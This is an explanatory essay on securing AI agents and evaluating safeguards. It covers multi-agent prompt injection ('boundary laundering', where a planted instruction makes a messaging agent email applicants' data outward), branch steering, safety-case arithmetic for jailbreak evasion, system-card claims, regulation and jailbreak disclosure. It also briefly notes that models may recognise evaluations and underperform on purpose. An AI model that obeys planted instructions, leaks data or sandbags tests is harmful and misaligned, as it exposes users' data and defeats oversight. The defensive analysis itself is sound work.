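Companies increasingly use systems in which one agent hands out work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In the paper's demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the database agent and the coordinating agent both treated as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request as trusted. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction in the summary and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

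Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with access to untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter blocks the instructions if any of their text came from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model can refer to the data by name but can't read it.

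The experiment tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacks per model in each condition. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
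| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that beat the agents with separate CaMeLs used boundary laundering. The low rates in that column don't show that laundering is hard, because the benchmark's attacks were static. GPT-5.5's zero without any protection is weak evidence for the same reason, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out. The main evidence for multi-CaMeL is the proof. The test adds only that 949 standard attacks revealed no obvious mistake in the software.

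On a separate benchmark of multi-step industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two. CaMeL's performance looks worse here than on AgentDojo, where it was "comparable", but the tasks and the arrangement of agents were different. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program.

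*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer, and *SPA* (2026) extends it to agents that persist from one request to the next.

A proof about a design applies to a product only if the software follows the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of where a value came from. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email mentions money. If the email doesn't mention money, the variable stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the email doesn't mention money. The paper also shows that information can leak when CaMeL reruns a program after a failure. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that their system never reruns failed programs, but concede that it inherits the labelling error. Their proof assumes that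 the interpreter keeps all untrusted text out of the instructions, which it might not do when a label is wrong.

### What these guarantees leave out

Even with a perfect interpreter, an attacker keeps some influence. If the teacher's program says to telephone the parent when the email is urgent and to write back otherwise, the sender can choose which happens by calling the email urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can't add actions but can pick the most harmful one the program allows. Garby and colleagues define a stricter property, under which untrusted data can affect an agent's actions or replies only by stopping it from finishing. Such an agent would be very secure, but it couldn't summarise an untrusted email, because the summary would depend on what the email said.

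The guarantee also does not make an answer true. Suppose the teacher asks for a summary of the morning's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to the reading model to leave out every complaint. The agent takes exactly the steps the teacher wanted and breaks no rule, but returns a misleading summary. Costa and colleagues exclude such attacks on the text itself from their guarantee. They suggest that a stricter policy could stop the agent from sending on any text from an untrusted source, but this would also block most honest summaries.

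These systems offer no protection against jailbreaks, because they treat the user's request as trusted. When a pupil asks the tutoring assistant for a whole essay, the pupil is the user, so CaMeL would plan how to write the essay and prevent outside documents from interfering with the plan.

System design can restrict users too, but doing so makes the system less general. Glukhov and colleagues describe an assistant that accepts only requests from an approved list and gives only approved replies. A school could check every hint in such a system before any pupil used it, and no wording would get an essay out of it, but the system would be closer to a large table of hints than to a general-purpose model. Some designs for agents make a milder version of this trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs gain security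 by explicitly preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

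## How do developers, evaluators and regulators judge that the evidence is enough?

A public chatbot can't work from a list of approved replies, and no proof covers everything its users might type. Someone, usually the developer, therefore has to decide on weaker evidence whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Outsiders can check the developer's reasoning only if it is written down.

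One way to judge whether the evidence is enough is the safety case, which engineers already use for other dangerous systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, borrows the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm, but once it is capable, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

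### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that releasing the model with safeguards would increase expected annual harm by less than a chosen amount.

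1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model), which gives a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against hours spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would interrupt the search, so it only tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account, and adds the time that a separate team needed to get round the identity checks.
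4. It combines the curves into an estimate of how long evading the safeguards takes for any number of requests.
5. An "uplift model" converts that time into risk.

The uplift model assumes that *a* people a year attempt the harm and that each success does damage *D*. If *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds, the yearly risk is

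*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards change only *p*. If an attempt would take one month with an unprotected model, and bypassing the safeguards takes another two, the attacker needs three months to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

In an example with invented figures, there are ten attempts a year, and the safeguards lengthen one month of work to three months and three months of work to twelve.

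| How long the person will try | Share of people | Success, no model | Success, unprotected model | Success, safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.014 | 0.190 | 0.028 |

The model would add 0.176 successes a year without safeguards and 0.014 with them, so the safeguards remove 92% of the added risk. If the developer has set its limit at 0.02 a year, it can release the model.

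The result depends heavily on guesses about how people would behave. If one person in ten tried for twelve months instead of three, the shares would become 50%, 30% and 20%. The added risk would rise to 0.023 and the model would fail, even though its safeguards were unchanged. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the evidence for these parameters and for the assumptions behind the formula is "expert assessment". They say that some of the assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

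Evasion time is easier to measure, but someone still has to choose whose time to measure. The safety case requires red-teamers more competent than the novices, so that the estimate is cautious. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak of one well-defended model in 2025. Adding seven hours to a project of several months would leave the last column of the table almost the same as the one before it. The imaginary developer avoids this by retraining its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has learned of, so an attacker may have to find a new one each day. Its low risk estimate therefore depends as much on detecting and fixing jailbreaks as on how hard the first one is to find.

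The developer also promises to keep red-teaming after release and to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices need a long time to finish an attempt. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm within days. They also acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause harm.

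The safety case rests on the now dated premise that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. This was assumed partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms, and a safety case written today would have to include its own tests for this.

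### Towards a common procedure

A safety case can follow any method its author likes, which makes two of them hard to compare. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommend five steps that any developer could follow. For the school's tutoring assistant, they might go like this:

1. State the requirement, including the attacker. "Pupils should not use the assistant to cheat" becomes "the safeguards must prevent a pupil with an ordinary account from getting a complete essay".
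2. List the safeguards. Some act on a user who already has access (refusals and filters), some control who gets access (school logins), and some keep the others working (a process for repairing jailbreaks).
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either produce some of it or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since pupils will find new techniques.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, show the reasoning to third parties, and consider publishing a redacted version.

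The principles leave the hard question, in the fifth step, for the developer to answer. They don't specify how low the attack success rate must be or how many hours of red-teaming are enough. One reason may be that the measurements are immature. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, declines to recommend a combination of safeguards because measuring their resilience to new attacks is still "an active research area".

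In June 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which proposes that developers report results on shared benchmarks so that outsiders can compare them. Developers would report how well their safeguards perform, how often they block harmless prompts, how easily people get past them, and how capable the model is after a jailbreak. The last measure matters because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. MLCommons' benchmark is an early attempt at a shared measure, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is an early attempt at a shared pass mark.

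GovAI also recommends a separate verdict for each major configuration, since a company may sell one model with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it gives Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a result from claude.ai may overstate how well the same model handles them in a product without those instructions.

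Safeguards also change after release, and GovAI wants developers to say how they will reassess them when new findings emerge. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have reduced robustness little or not at all, but the thousands of hours of red-teaming before the June launch can't show this because they tested the stricter version.

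GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are incomplete because current evaluations mostly examine the model rather than account controls or monitoring. It outlines composite "safeguard levels" that would combine evidence on all three to rate how well a deployment withstands different kinds of attacker.

### What the latest system cards claim

Developers publish most of their robustness claims in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table grades the headline claims from Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), and OpenAI's account of Astra's development. The last column describes only what each headline claim leaves out, since the full documents give more detail.

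| System | Headline claim | Grade of evidence | Missing from the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No evidence of a critical-severity cyber jailbreak | Failed search | Hours, attackers' access, definition of "critical" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported | Benchmark averages | Success rates, attackers' number of tries |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | Benchmark average, on an outside test | Success rate, threat model |
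| GPT-6 Astra | Refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark average, on the developer's own test | Number and source of requests |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison without a figure | Success rates, threat model |

None of these is a certificate or a statistical bound. The claim about critical-severity jailbreaks also allows for any number of less severe ones. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The version customers use, with those safeguards, might do better.

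OpenAI's percentages are the most informative of the five claims. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. The precision of the 8.5% figure depends on how many requests were tested. If OpenAI had drawn 200 at random from a larger source, the 95% interval for that source would run from roughly 5% to 13%, and with 2,000 it would run from 7% to 10%. The figure covers only the model's refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so 8.5% probably overstates how often an attack on the whole product succeeds. On the other hand, an attacker who made ten independent tries, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get at least one answer 59% of the time.

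Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on measuring jailbreak severity and on robustness in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Its contents list places the sections on independent outside testing with the capability assessments, not in the safeguards chapter. For prompt injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. This is a better method than using a fixed list of attacks, though the developer is still testing its own product.

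*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. If the judges' mistakes were independent and each judge wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies, the panel would wrongly confirm about one harmless reply in 2,000. But if each judge recognised 80% of real jailbreaks, the panel would confirm only 74% of them. A strict panel therefore makes the reported successes more credible but undercounts the total.

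### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most explicit legal duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones, to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

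The EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum effort to search for attacks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are robust enough under pressure such as jailbreaking, to test whether people can circumvent them, and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. A developer can meet these terms with a well-documented search that found no successful attack. The developer decides what counts as "robust enough" through its own risk analysis, which the Commission can then challenge.

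California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they released a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about these risks, which gave developers a legal reason to word their robustness claims carefully. It set no minimum level of robustness.

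The federal approach has been less formal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* mentions a White House executive order that created a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. Yet in June 2026 the government placed export controls on Fable 5 within days of its launch because of a jailbreak. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials who "improvised" and passed on their concerns about the safeguards through informal channels. A company in this position can't know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government.

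The AI Security Institute's principles are recommendations, so developers aren't legally required to follow them. According to the trade association techUK (2024), when the institute began testing models, it did not intend its results to certify them as "safe" or "unsafe". The testing is a serious examination, but a developer can cite it without having passed.

### More proof or faster repair

With no pass mark, one option is to demand stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. GovAI recommends something similar for biology, where safeguards would have to become stricter as models become more helpful to an attacker. A school loses little if it fixes its assistant only after a pupil has extracted an essay, but a fix would come too late for the victims if someone had already extracted usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

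Developers may be unable to produce evidence as strong as the harm seems to require. Even three million trials without a successful attack would only limit the success rate on similar requests to about one in a million, which is little protection against an attacker who searches for the exception. A very strict standard could therefore amount to a ban on general release. Some supporters would accept that, since a developer that can't show its product is safe has no obvious right to sell it. Opponents can reply that attackers would turn to open-weight models with weaker safeguards, while hospitals and laboratories would lose a useful tool. That reply is weaker when the withheld model can do something that no open-weight model can.

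The alternative is to accept that every safeguard will sometimes fail, use several, watch for failures and repair them quickly. OpenAI says it layers refusals, classifiers, later detection and action against abusers. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten does when the same disguise fools all three. A competent attacker will look for that disguise. Layers help most when they examine different things. A filter that reads one reply and a monitor that reviews an account's behaviour over a month are less likely to share a weakness than two filters trained on the same examples.

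Much of the disagreement depends on whether the harm takes longer than the repair. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation it does, so monitoring and repair are enough. When an attacker needs only one answer, the developer has to rely on evidence from before the release. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak shows what a repair can involve. The company withdrew the model from everybody, and by 1 July, less than three weeks after the export controls, Poireault was reporting that it had returned with a new classifier. That would have met the one-month deadline, but only because of the withdrawal.

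A developer can also reduce what it has to prove by limiting who gets the riskier version. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone with what it calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The claim about Mythos then depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

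### Who has to prove it

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the system best and profits from its release. If critics had to prove danger, a model that nobody had tested would count as robust. But without a standard of proof, the developer could either never meet its burden or never fail to meet it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers didn't know what result would have changed that decision. He described the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". His complaint concerns capabilities, but it applies equally to a developer that reports its red-teaming without having said beforehand what result would have stopped the release.

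Outsiders can test the developer's case only if they have access to the right systems. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, follows a standard called AEF-1 that it helped to write. It tests versions of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards, and also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. Both are necessary for a safety case like Clymer and colleagues', because tests of the customer version show how hard the safeguards are to evade, while tests without safeguards show what an attacker gains by evading them.

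Access to a model doesn't give an evaluator power over how the developer responds to the findings. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers. Adam Gleave, who heads it, and Rich Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Reporting a jailbreak

People without such contacts find it harder to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for doing so. To report weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher had to be accepted onto a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak,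 with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

These arrangements also distort the evidence that reaches the public. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants to discuss any jailbreaks they find, "even resolved ones", without its consent. A developer can announce that a search found no jailbreaks, while people who know of a search that did may have agreed not to say so. The developer also grades the severity of each report, often by unpublished criteria, and a low grade protects its reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports at all, since a written record could later help prove negligence.

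Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a fixed delay. Governments and other affected developers would be told sooner. Anthropic already runs a similar programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone may join without a non-disclosure agreement. Google objects that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, since fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even where Google is right, developers can still accept reports and allow a longer delay before publication.

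A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by one public standard and alert every affected developer. Conventional software has had one since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to the center. A central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, but the clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer takes to repair a jailbreak. A safety case could then use these measured times instead of the one-month figure that Clymer and colleagues had to pick arbitrarily.
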